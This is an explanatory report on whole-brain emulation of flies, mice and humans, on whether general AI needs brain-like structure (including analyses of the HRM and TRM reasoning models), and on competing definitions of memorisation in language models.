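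On the roadmap's scale of detail, this is a level 4 model. It doesn't reach grade 3 for performance, because the simulated brain is silent by default and so has no sleeping or waking state. It does show that wiring and a crude rule for how neurons behave can explain a good deal about two circuits, one for feeding and one for grooming.

### The "uploaded" flies of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that a version of the same brain model had controlled a simulated body. The announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), claimed "91% behavior accuracy". That number matches the share of correct predictions in the 2024 paper. Those predictions were about which neurons respond to a stimulus or trigger a movement, so they don't measure how closely a walking virtual fly resembles a real one.

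Andregg acknowledged that nobody had scanned the fly's body, so Eon could not trace the motor neurons that drive its legs. The company had to link brain activity to movements in other ways. The critical essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes Eon's admission that it chose some of these links "somewhat arbitrarily" by hand, and that the visual system shown in its video was "somewhat decorative". According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had released code for the brain model, which was already public, but not for the new part that connected it to a body.

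The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the pieces. It also describes an experiment in which Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. The team used reinforcement learning to train a separate network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The hybrid walked, and since worms have no legs, the skill must have come largely from the training. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, told The Transmitter that a random network attached to the body the same way might walk as well. Shiu partly agreed with the critics and said he might prefer to call Eon's fly a "digital twin or an embodied model".

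Better wiring data arrived later in the year. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, a team led by Harvard Medical School and Princeton published a connectome in June of an adult fly's brain and nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord. In September, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) presented the equivalent for a male, covering about 166,700 neurons according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The nerve cord carries signals between the brain and the body, so modellers now have to guess less about how the brain moves the legs and wings.

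Within days, people posted videos of the male connectome playing computer games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes one developer who fed frames of the shooting game *Doom* to the model's sensory neurons and stimulated two dopamine neurons whenever the player took damage. In another video, Mario jumped around and kept bumping into walls.

Mineault looked for the source code behind such demonstrations and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of those he could examine had no complete loop from sensation through the connectome to movement. The developer of a fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said it had overtrained on a single track and couldn't play others. The fly hardly used its visual input. In other projects, developers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome's own weights until it produced the right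 output. With enough training of that kind, success is weak evidence about the biological wiring, as with the worm in a fly's body.

### What fixed synapses leave out

Shiu and colleagues' model has no plasticity. Andregg said in March that Eon's fly had none either and could not form long-term memories. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on seven features, including plasticity, how complete the wiring is and how much of the brain the model covers. A model whose synapses never change gets the lowest grade for plasticity, however good its connectome.

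A brain model with fixed synapses can show how a brain uses abilities it already has, but not how it acquires new ones. A live fly, for example, learns to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock. But a simulated fly of this kind would respond to the thousandth pairing of smell and shock much as it did to the first, because experience doesn't change its connections.

An otherwise accurate model of a human brain with the same limitation could perhaps hold a conversation and use what the original person knew, but it could never learn a new job. Hendrycks and colleagues recorded a similar gap when they gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage. A brain simulation would do better than a language model here only if its builders also got the rules of plasticity right.

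The fly is also well suited to models that leave out learning. Brains vary little from one fly to another, and Mineault notes that their wiring drives much of what flies do, whereas learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex. A method that works for a fly's feeding reflex could therefore fail for the abilities people mean by general intelligence.

### From a fly to a mouse and a human

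The mouse brain has around 70 million neurons and the human brain around 86 billion. The table's calculated figures are these counts multiplied by estimates from Schons and from the 2025 report, which he co-wrote. The storage figures come directly from the report.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Memory to run a simple model (15–30 kilobytes per neuron) | 1–2 terabytes | 1.3–2.6 petabytes |
| Storage for the scan (10-nanometre resolution) | About 1 exabyte | 2–2.8 zettabytes |
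| Proofreading the wiring ($1,000 per neuron) | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| Proofreading with 80 times less labour | $0.9 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Recording every neuron (200 readings a second each) | 14 billion readings a second | 17.2 trillion readings a second |

Computing power is not the main obstacle. A current graphics chip has up to 288 gigabytes of memory, so four to eight of them could hold the simple mouse model. Estimates of the processing it needs range from about 0.1 quadrillion operations a second in the 2025 report to 5 to 10 quadrillion in Schons's later essay, and both are feasible. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain time took ten hours. They had inferred the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, so the simulation was more a test of computers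 than a model of a real person's brain.

Mapping the wiring is harder, mostly because of proofreading. The male fly connectome took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is nearly half an hour per neuron. Schons says that a mouse neuron, with its longer and more numerous branches, can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, 70 million mouse neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, or about 1.6 million working years.

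Google's tracing software PATHFINDER cuts the human work of proofreading by a factor of about 80, according to Schons, and the lower proofreading costs in the table assume this saving. The cost before the saving is uncertain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust put proofreading for a whole mouse brain at $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron, and dividing that by 80 gives $90–260 million. Other methods could reduce the cost further. Researchers can now swell brain tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses, and the non-profit E11 Bio labels neurons with protein "barcodes" that make them easier to tell apart. It is reasonable to hope for a mouse connectome for a few hundred million dollars, but a human one would still be extremely expensive.

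The worst bottleneck is recording living brains. The largest optical recordings read each of a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, or about 20 million readings a second in total. Recording the whole mouse brain would need 700 times as many, and the human brain 860,000 times as many. Money alone won't close this gap, because light doesn't reach deep neurons and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Unlike a dead brain, which researchers can take years to image, a living brain also has to survive the experiment.

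Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to collect wiring, chemistry and activity from the same small animals, learn how to infer activity from structure, and apply the results to brains that nobody can record in full. Nobody knows whether this will work. Even a perfect scan won't be enough if two neurons that look alike can behave very differently.

Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he suggests about $1 billion for a first mouse emulation in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human one by the late 2040s. He rightly allows for ten times the cost, another ten years for the mouse and another 20 to 50 for the human. The human budget looks low beside his estimate of roughly $100 billion for a first human connectome, so he seems to assume that mapping the wiring will become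 much cheaper. Eon is far more optimistic and said in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Given the state of the fly models, that seems very unlikely unless Eon is using "emulate" in a much weaker sense than in the roadmap.

### Whether emulation could come first

Some people have nevertheless expected brain emulation to arrive before any other kind of general AI. The argument goes roughly like this:

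1. To copy a brain, you need to know its parts and the rules by which they interact, but not how they add up to intelligence.
2. Scanning and computing improve fairly predictably, so copying is mainly a matter of time and money.
3. Other routes to general AI depend on insights that nobody can schedule.
4. So emulation could well come first.

Sandberg and Bostrom supplied the first three steps. They wrote that emulation seemed achievable, based on extrapolation from current technology, whereas there was no clear measure of how far AI was from success. They did not take step 4, and they mentioned that AI might overtake emulation. The economist Robin Hanson went further in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which describes a society in which emulations arrived first.

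The best-known reply is that neuroscience might lead to general AI, but not through emulation. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues that the brain's learning algorithms are probably much simpler than everything a brain has learned with them. Similarly, the program that trains a language model is short, but the trained network has billions of parameters. If brains are similar, researchers who understood the learning algorithms could write their own version and train it from scratch, without scanning anyone's brain. They could then build brain-like AI well before anyone understood the brain fully enough to emulate it.

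Eon's own aims lend some support to this reply. Andregg lists discovering "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented" as one use of emulation. A company that found such an algorithm while working towards emulating a human brain would have little reason to wait for the rest of the scan before using it.

Step 1 is also weaker than it looks. An emulation at grade 4 has to learn, so its builders must know the rules of plasticity, which are a large part of what an AI designer would want from neuroscience. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves say that emulation requires some functional understanding, if only to decide which data matter. Still, a team could in principle know how each synapse changes, and copy it, without knowing how to build a useful learner.

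The main question is how much of human intelligence comes from a fairly compact learning algorithm and how much from intricate inborn structure. If inborn structure matters most, partial knowledge of the brain may be of little use and copying it becomes more attractive, but the copy also has to get more of the details right, which makes emulation slower and more expensive. The importance of learning in the mammalian cortex somewhat supports Byrnes's view.

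Step 3 has lost the most plausibility since 2008. It was reasonable then to think that AI research had no steady path to follow, but language models have since improved for years, largely through more data, computation and training. On Schons's dates, a human emulation would come first only if every other approach fell short of general AI for at least another two decades. AI tools such as PATHFINDER could bring those dates forward, but Schons doubts that they will speed up the whole process, because many of its stages involve handling brain tissue and can go only as fast as the chemistry allows.

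## Whether general intelligence needs structure that today's networks lack

On Schons's dates, a human brain emulation is about two decades away. The delay would matter a great deal if a general AI had to work like a brain. The argument that it must has four premises:

1. The human brain is the only system that everyone accepts as generally intelligent.
2. Its intelligence depends on particular features of the brain.
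3. Today's networks lack those features.
4. Nothing else could do the same job.

If all four are true, anyone who wants a general AI has to copy the relevant features from the brain.

The first premise is true but gives the conclusion little support, because a single example can't show which of its features are necessary for general intelligence. For example, the brain runs on glucose, but nobody thinks a general AI has to.

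Comparing species provides a little evidence. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), an imagined debate between a believer and a sceptic about scaling, cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass. This suggests that human intelligence came largely from having more of what other primates have. But rodent brains gain far fewer neurons as they get bigger, so the primate design seems to have mattered as well as the size.

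### Which features of the brain

The second premise is hard to assess without a definition of "feature". In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining a system that processes information. The computational level is what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level is how it represents the information and what steps it follows. The implementation level is the physical machinery. A cash register, for example, adds prices. It might add decimal digits from right to left or work in binary, using either gears or transistors.

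Multiple realisability is the philosophical idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state or ability. Hilary Putnam made it famous in the 1960s. He argued that pain can't simply be a particular state of the human brain if an octopus, with a very different nervous system, can also be in pain. If intelligence is multiply realisable too, a transformer's silicon hardware and lack of neurons don't rule it out, though this wouldn't show that a transformer is intelligent.

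The argument for copying the brain is weakest at the implementation level, because nobody has shown that intelligence requires spikes or neurotransmitters. It is almost trivial at the computational level, since a general AI has to do what a general intelligence does. It is interesting at the algorithmic level, because the brain may learn or represent things in a way that any practical general intelligence would have to share.

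AI and the brain share at least one algorithm, temporal difference learning. A system predicts how much reward is coming, makes a new prediction a moment later, and corrects the earlier one by the difference. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described it mathematically in the 1980s. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, this was years before anyone realised that the brain's dopamine system uses the same algorithm. The example suggests that some of the brain's algorithms are useful for AI, and that engineers can find them without scanning a brain.

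### Aircraft and birds

People who doubt that AI must copy the brain often point out that aircraft don't flap their wings. Marr argued, in a related comparison, that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers, when one needs aerodynamics. Aircraft designers did copy a method of control from birds, though not their feathers. The Wright brothers noticed that soaring birds twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and they built a glider whose wings could twist.

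The comparison fails in two ways. First, aircraft designers could measure lift in a wind tunnel, so they knew whether a wing worked even if it looked nothing like a bird's. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence, and they disagree about whether a high test score shows intelligence. Second, an aircraft does only part of what a bird does. It can't land on a branch, find its own food or heal a damaged wing. That doesn't matter for crossing the Atlantic, but a general intelligence is supposed to have the whole range of abilities, and a machine that is superb at some of them may just be a very good narrow AI.

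Neither failure shows that copying the brain is necessary. To establish the fourth premise, we would have to rule out every other design, including those nobody has thought of. Sublime (2024) argues in *The AI Race* that deep neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. One of his examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which beat professional players in 2019. At first it could play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it knew. DeepMind later covered all three races by training a separate agent for each. Almost any human player can adapt to a new map, so AlphaStar did lack an ability that people have. But its failure doesn't show that the ability can only come from copying the brain.

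### Structures that might be added

The weaker claim that today's networks need some additional structure, whether or not the brain has it, is much easier to defend. Its supporters disagree about what is missing.

LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, a component that predicts how the world will change and how the system's own actions will affect it. Predicting every pixel of a video is wasteful because most of the detail, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, is unpredictable and unimportant. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns a scene into a list of numbers, and another predicts the list for a part of the scene that is hidden or still to come. Training reduces the distance between the predicted list and the real one, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. However, the encoder could also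 make every prediction correct by giving all scenes the same list, which would then carry no information about the scene, so designers have to take extra measures to prevent this.

A system with such a model can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model and choosing the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. The newsletter Transformer reports that a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen before, but planning of this kind still works only for fairly short and specific tasks. World models also may not need a special design. Patel mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer only on transcripts of Othello games, then found that they could reconstruct the board position from the network's internal state. Nobody had built a model of the board into the network, though an Othello board is a very small world to model.

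Sutton puts more weight on learning from experience. A language model learns what people have written, which is different from acting and finding out what happens. He wants an agent that pursues a goal, receives rewards and keeps learning for as long as it runs. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 already learn from the results of their own attempts, but mostly on problems with checkable answers, and the learning stops when training ends. Learning from experience can also be slow. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, far more than any human driver. A good world model might reduce the trial and error needed, which is why LeCun wants to combine world models with learning from experience.

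GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, a gap that continual learning would address. The obvious approach is to keep training the network while people use it, but training on new material changes the parameters that earlier skills depend on, so the network can lose those skills. This problem is known as catastrophic forgetting. To counter it, engineers can mix old examples in with the new ones, or penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. An influential theory holds that the brain solves the problem by storing new experiences quickly in the hippocampus, which then replays them so that the cortex can learn from them slowly. A much less brain-like solution is to let a model write notes to a file and read them later. Notes work well for remembering facts, but they are probably a poor substitute for practising a skill.

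Marcus wants built-in symbols and rules, and an example from his early work shows why. Suppose a simple network learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, and so end in 0. Given 1111, it tends to answer 1110. During training, the last input was always 0, so the connections from it never changed, and the correct last output was also always 0. A program with the rule "output = *x*" would copy any number correctly.

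The training data also fit the rule "copy everything but the last digit, then write 0", so the network's answer is consistent with the data, though people find the simpler rule more natural. Later designs such as the transformer reduce this particular problem, because they apply the same parameters at every position and can reuse at one position what they learned at another. Marcus's general worry about unfamiliar inputs remains, and one possible answer is a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic program. In DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, announced in 2024, a language model suggests a new point or line to draw, and a symbolic program derives everything that follows by fixed rules. It solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Marcus can reasonably count this result in favour of hybrids, although the network is an ordinary one and the rules are in a separate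 program.

In 2023, Anthony Zador and more than twenty other researchers proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must behave as well as the real one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on perception and movement before it produced language, and the researchers suspect that abstract thought depends on those older abilities. The test would expose weaknesses that written exams miss, but it doesn't specify a mechanism, and a machine could pass it without working like a beaver inside. Language models have also acquired abilities in the opposite order, reaching research mathematics before physical skills such as dam-building. Zador's group could reply that the models learned those abilities from text written by people with bodies, which is hard to rule out.

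### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton also made the best-known argument against building in too much. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" describes a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers put their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the program loses to one that relies on general methods (search and learning) and far more computation. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Search and learning keep improving as computation gets cheaper, whereas human knowledge of a subject grows more slowly. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, and that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover them.

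Deep Blue, with its largely hand-built scoring formula, is an awkward example for him. Speech recognition and Go fit the pattern better.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in "A Better Lesson". He noted that convolutional networks succeed at vision partly because people built in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. In his view, human ingenuity had moved into designing networks and preparing training data. He also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, argued that pure learning does well where data is almost unlimited, as in a game with a perfect simulator. Where data is scarce or conditions change, he said, a model of how the data came about can make up for what is missing.

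I think both replies are compatible with a narrower version of the lesson, that researchers should avoid building in knowledge of a particular subject, most clearly hand-written rules about grammar or medicine. Continual learning and learned world models are general methods, so the lesson hardly counts against them. Copying a brain's learning algorithm would also be acceptable, but copying its wiring neuron by neuron would build in contents that nobody understands. The essay doesn't endorse language models either. Sutton told Patel in 2025 that he regards them as a dead end because they depend on human text instead of their own experience.

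### A brain-inspired model and its rivals

Researchers can better judge whether a structure is needed by removing it and measuring what happens. Others have since done this with the design in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Wang works at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before it must output something. Reasoning models get round this by writing out their steps, which Wang and colleagues call "a crutch". Their design was meant to do the steps inside the network instead.

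They took three principles from the brain: higher areas guide lower ones, the higher areas work more slowly, and signals loop back. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two small transformers, each with its own internal state. The fast state *L* and the slow state *H* change as follows, where *x* is the puzzle:

*L* ← *f*(*L*, *H*, *x*), twice

*H* ← *g*(*H*, *L*), once

The program runs this cycle twice and reads an answer from *H*. An outer loop repeats the whole process up to 16 times, each time starting from the states the previous pass left. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct solution after every pass and adjusts the parameters. Each transformer has four layers, so a full run is equivalent to 6 × 4 × 16 = 384 layers.

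HRM has 27 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle, plus altered copies of many of them. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%.

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse cortex, using a measure called the participation ratio:

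PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the amount of variation in the network's activity along one direction. If activity varied equally in ten directions and not at all in others, PR would be 10. Before training, the slow and fast states had nearly the same PR. After training on Sudoku, PR was about 90 for the slow state and 30 for the fast one, a ratio of 3. The corresponding ratio in the mouse cortex is about 2.25. The similarity is intriguing, but "Hierarchical Reasoning Model" acknowledges that a correlation can't show that the brain-like organisation is why HRM solves puzzles.

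The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, then reported in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When the foundation replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, the score came within about 5 points of HRM's. HRM also used more computation, which may explain some of that gap. The outer loop mattered far more. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score.

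HRM's training also complicates the claim that it reasons about new puzzles. When it answers a puzzle, it is given only the test grid and an identification code, without the worked examples, so it must have learned during training which rule goes with that code. The developers therefore train it on the worked examples of the test puzzles, though not on the answers. ARC Prize found that HRM still scored 31% when trained on those puzzles alone, compared with 41% when all the other training puzzles were included. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that HRM's successor also depends on the code, scoring zero when the code was wrong or blank.

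That successor is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, dropped the biological rationale and used one two-layer network for both jobs. She described *H* as the current answer and *L* as working notes. The network revises the notes six times, then revises the answer.

| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the network | 27 million | 5–7 million |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0% | 87.4% |
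| Maze-Hard | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0% | 7.8% |

Her ablations on Sudoku are the most direct test of the brain-inspired parts:

| Version of TRM | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| Full model | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4% |
| Four layers with fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| Seven states | 77.6% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| Error traced back through the last steps only | 56.5% |

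The last row shows the effect of a shortcut from HRM. Training normally traces an error back through all the steps that led to it, but HRM traced it only through the final update of each state. Wang and colleagues defended this partly as more biologically plausible, because a brain is unlikely to store its whole recent history and replay it backwards. Putting the shortcut back into TRM hurt performance more than any other change in the table.

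The parameter counts are a little misleading for the ARC puzzles. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* that the counts leave out the table of identification codes, which has about 449 million parameters in both models. The table holds 512 numbers for each of some 876,000 versions of the puzzles. Each answer uses only one row, so the computation is small, but the whole model stores far more than 7 million parameters.

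Several studies in 2026 re-examined whether the two levels are needed. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, compared HRM with four other networks on Sudoku. Networks that repeatedly revised a single state did about as well as HRM, and one of them solved slightly more puzzles, while those that didn't revise a state did much worse. They also found that the "high-level" state held the developing solution in Sudoku, but the "low-level" state held the intermediate path in mazes. This doesn't fit very well with a fixed division between a planner and a worker.

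Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, compared shared and separate networks with the same number of parameters and found that neither was consistently better. Their best model, with 13.6 million parameters, reached 98.4% on Sudoku and 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1. They attribute these scores mainly to more stable training. The comparison is evidence against separate modules, but because the model still updates two states at different rates, it leaves open whether separate speeds help.

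There is some evidence that they do. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, reduced TRM to a single state with 512 channels. At every step, each channel mixes its old value *s* with the network's new output *o*:

*s* ← (1 − *a*)*s* + *ao*

The rate *a* ranges from 1 in the fastest channel, which keeps only the latest output, to 1/49 in the slowest. The program reads the answer from the slower half of the channels. This version scored 3.8 points higher than TRM on Sudoku and 5.4 points higher than TRM's published score on ARC-AGI-1. Glass and colleagues think that slow channels discourage memorisation, because information has to persist for many steps before it affects the answer. So the separation of speeds, one of the three principles from the brain, may have been useful, but in a much simpler form and for a reason unrelated to planning.

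None of these models is close to general. Developers train a separate copy for each kind of puzzle, and the version of TRM that did best on Sudoku scored zero on mazes. Even in 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau listed the large language model Grok-4 at 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1, well above TRM. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that HRM tends to settle on the first stable state it reaches, even when it is a wrong answer. Shakhvalieva and colleagues suggest using such networks as tools that a language model could call for narrow subproblems.

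Sapient has tried to make the design more general. In May 2026 Sapient Intelligence (2026) announced HRM-Text, a language model with a billion parameters, and claimed that it needed only a thousandth of the training tokens of leading models. The company's page for *HRM-Text-1B* describes the training data as structured public datasets, so the saving could come from the choice of data as much as from the design. *Mimir* (2026), which builds on HRM-Text, classes that model as a looped transformer, a network that applies the same layers repeatedly. To show that the brain-inspired part helps, one would have to train a looped transformer with only one speed on the same data and find that it does worse.

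## What counts as memorising, and the extreme case of a lookup table

HRM and TRM each store a code for every puzzle they train on, then run a single small network on all the puzzles. Whether that counts as memorising depends partly on what the word means. So far in this report, it has roughly meant storing information about particular training examples. Researchers need a more exact definition to measure memorisation, and the definitions they use differ.

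### Three definitions

The most common test is whether a model will repeat its training data word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) split a passage of training data into a prefix *p*, *k* tokens long, and a continuation *s*. They call *s* "extractable with *k* tokens of context" if the model outputs exactly *s* when given *p*, choosing the most probable token at each step. For example, if the training data include "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", it has memorised the number in this sense.

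They ran the test on the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, 825 gigabytes of text. The continuations were 50 tokens long, or about 25 words. The largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile. On a second sample, which deliberately included many repeated passages, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages the model could reproduce by 19 percentage points. The largest model completed 33% of these passages correctly when given a prefix of 50 tokens, and 65% when given 450. A model that fails to repeat a passage may therefore still have stored it.

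This definition has many variants. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) lists the Gemini, Gemma and Llama teams among those that have used some version of it. Looser variants accept near-copies, or sample many completions instead of one. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes a version in which a string counts as memorised if it has at least a probability *p* of appearing in one or more of *n* completions. A string with a 1% chance of appearing in each completion has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) allows any prompt, and treats memorisation as stronger when the string occurred in fewer training examples.

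The choice of variant greatly affects the result. Researchers who prompted GPT-2 without using its training data found only 600 memorised examples, or 0.00000015% of the dataset. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes such attacks as giving a loose lower bound on total memorisation, whereas prompting with real training text gives a loose upper bound. Outsiders can't easily get the upper bound for a model such as ChatGPT, because they don't know what it was trained on.

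A second definition concerns what an example contributed to training. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers a training algorithm *A* and a dataset *S* of labelled examples, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them. The memorisation score of example *i*, with input *xᵢ* and label *yᵢ*, is:

mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = Pr[*h*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*] − Pr[*h*′(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*]

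Here *h* is a model trained on all of *S*, and *h*′ is a model trained on *S* without example *i*. These are probabilities because random choices during training can produce different models from the same data. If models label a photograph correctly 95% of the time when trained on it and 20% of the time when not, the score is 0.75. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when its score exceeds a fixed threshold such as 0.5.

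The average score over all the examples equals the expected gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. A network that is right about every training image and 70% of new ones therefore has an average score of about 0.3. Feldman used the definition to prove that memorising labels can be necessary for the best possible accuracy. The definition is hard to apply to language models because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, it requires training hundreds or thousands of models.

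The third definition measures memorisation in bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, wanted to separate what a model knows about its particular training data from what it knows about the world that produced the data. They define "unintended memorisation" as:

H(*X* | Θ) − H(*X* | Θ, Θ̂)

- *X* is the training data.
- Θ is the process that generated the data, including any general rules behind it.
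- Θ̂ is the trained model.
- H(*X* | Θ) is the entropy of the data given Θ, which is roughly how many bits it would take to write the data down for someone who already knew Θ.
- H(*X* | Θ, Θ̂) is the number of bits it would take if that person also had the trained model.

Morris and colleagues define memorisation as the information about the data that a trained model adds for someone who already knows the general rules. They call the rest of the model's information about the data generalisation.

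Nobody knows the true Θ for English text, so a reference model stands in for it, usually a larger model trained on much more data. Entropy is defined for random variables, but here there is only one dataset and one trained model, so the measure uses the length of the shortest description of the data instead. No program can calculate that length in general, so it is estimated from the models' predictions. A text to which a model gives probability *q* can be compressed to about −log₂ *q* bits. When both models are available, the estimate uses the higher of their two probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 1/1,024 and the trained model gives it 1/2. The sentence takes 10 bits with the reference model alone and 1 bit with both, so the trained model has memorised 9 bits of it.

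### One sum under each definition

Morris and colleagues use an example to explain why they wanted a new definition. Suppose the training data include the question "What is 2 to the power 100?" with its answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376, and the model answers correctly. It could have learned to multiply and calculated the answer, or stored the 31 digits without being able to calculate any other large power of 2. Storing a random 31-digit number takes about 103 bits.

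| How the model gets the answer | Carlini and colleagues | Feldman | Morris and colleagues, if the reference model can calculate it | Morris and colleagues, if the reference model can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates it | Memorised | About 0 | About 0 bits | About 103 bits |
| Stored it from a single example | Memorised | About 1 | About 0 bits | About 103 bits |
| Stored it from many copies | Memorised | About 0 | About 0 bits | About 103 bits |

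Extraction gives the same result in every row because the test only compares the output with the training data. Carlini and colleagues measured the size of this problem by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different text. It completed about 6% of the passages correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, which a model can complete without having seen the passage. So most of what they extracted from GPT-Neo had been memorised. The proportion can be much lower for other models and training data. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on a large set of text with no duplicates, the models completed training passages hardly more often than new ones.

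Feldman's definition works well when the answer occurred only once in the training data. Removing that example would make the model get the answer wrong if it had stored the digits, but not if it could multiply. If the training data contain a thousand copies, removing one makes almost no difference, so the score is close to 0 even if the model learned the answer entirely by rote. Researchers can avoid this by removing all the copies together, if they can find them.

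The bits in the last two columns depend on the reference model. A reference model that can calculate the answer needs almost no bits to write it down, so the trained model has nothing left to save and scores zero even if it merely stored the digits. If the reference model can't do the sum, a trained model that calculates the answer scores as though it had memorised it. The measure helps show how much a network has learned beyond the chosen reference model, but not how the network arrived at a particular answer.

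A better test is to ask for 2 to the power 101. A model that had only stored the original answer would fail. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, apply a related idea to models that write and analyse computer programs. They change the prompt in ways a person would ignore, increase the changes in steps, and record the largest drop in performance between consecutive steps. They hypothesise that performance drops abruptly on memorised material and gradually otherwise.

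Djiré and colleagues tested eight models on 19 sets of problems. StarCoder had sensitivity scores of up to 0.8 on one set of programming problems, while QwenCoder stayed below 0.4 on most sets. Scores were fairly low, at 0.2 to 0.4, on Defects4J, a collection of software bugs that many researchers suspected models had memorised. They acknowledge that a sharp drop can also mean the model never knew enough about that kind of problem. A small drop doesn't rule out memorisation, because stored material need not be an exact copy. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes research on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a passage together from similar passages that overlap. Such memory could survive small changes to the prompt.

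### Interpolation, overfitting and retrieval

People often use "memorisation" to mean interpolation, which has two meanings. In learning theory, a model interpolates if it fits every one of its training examples, whether or not it has learned a rule. When Chollet said that language models work by "memorization and interpolation", he was using the other meaning, which is estimating the answer to a new case from known cases on either side. For example, someone who knows the prices of an 80-square-metre flat and a 100-square-metre flat in the same street can make a good guess at the price of a 90-square-metre one. The guess isn't a stored memory, but it relies on similar examples, so the same method may be badly wrong for a castle.

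A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training data in a way that makes it perform worse on new cases. It can memorise without overfitting. For example, storing somebody's phone number doesn't make its answers to other questions worse if nothing else about the model changes. Feldman notes that random forests and AdaBoost, two older learning methods, can reach their best accuracy on new cases even when they fit their training data perfectly.

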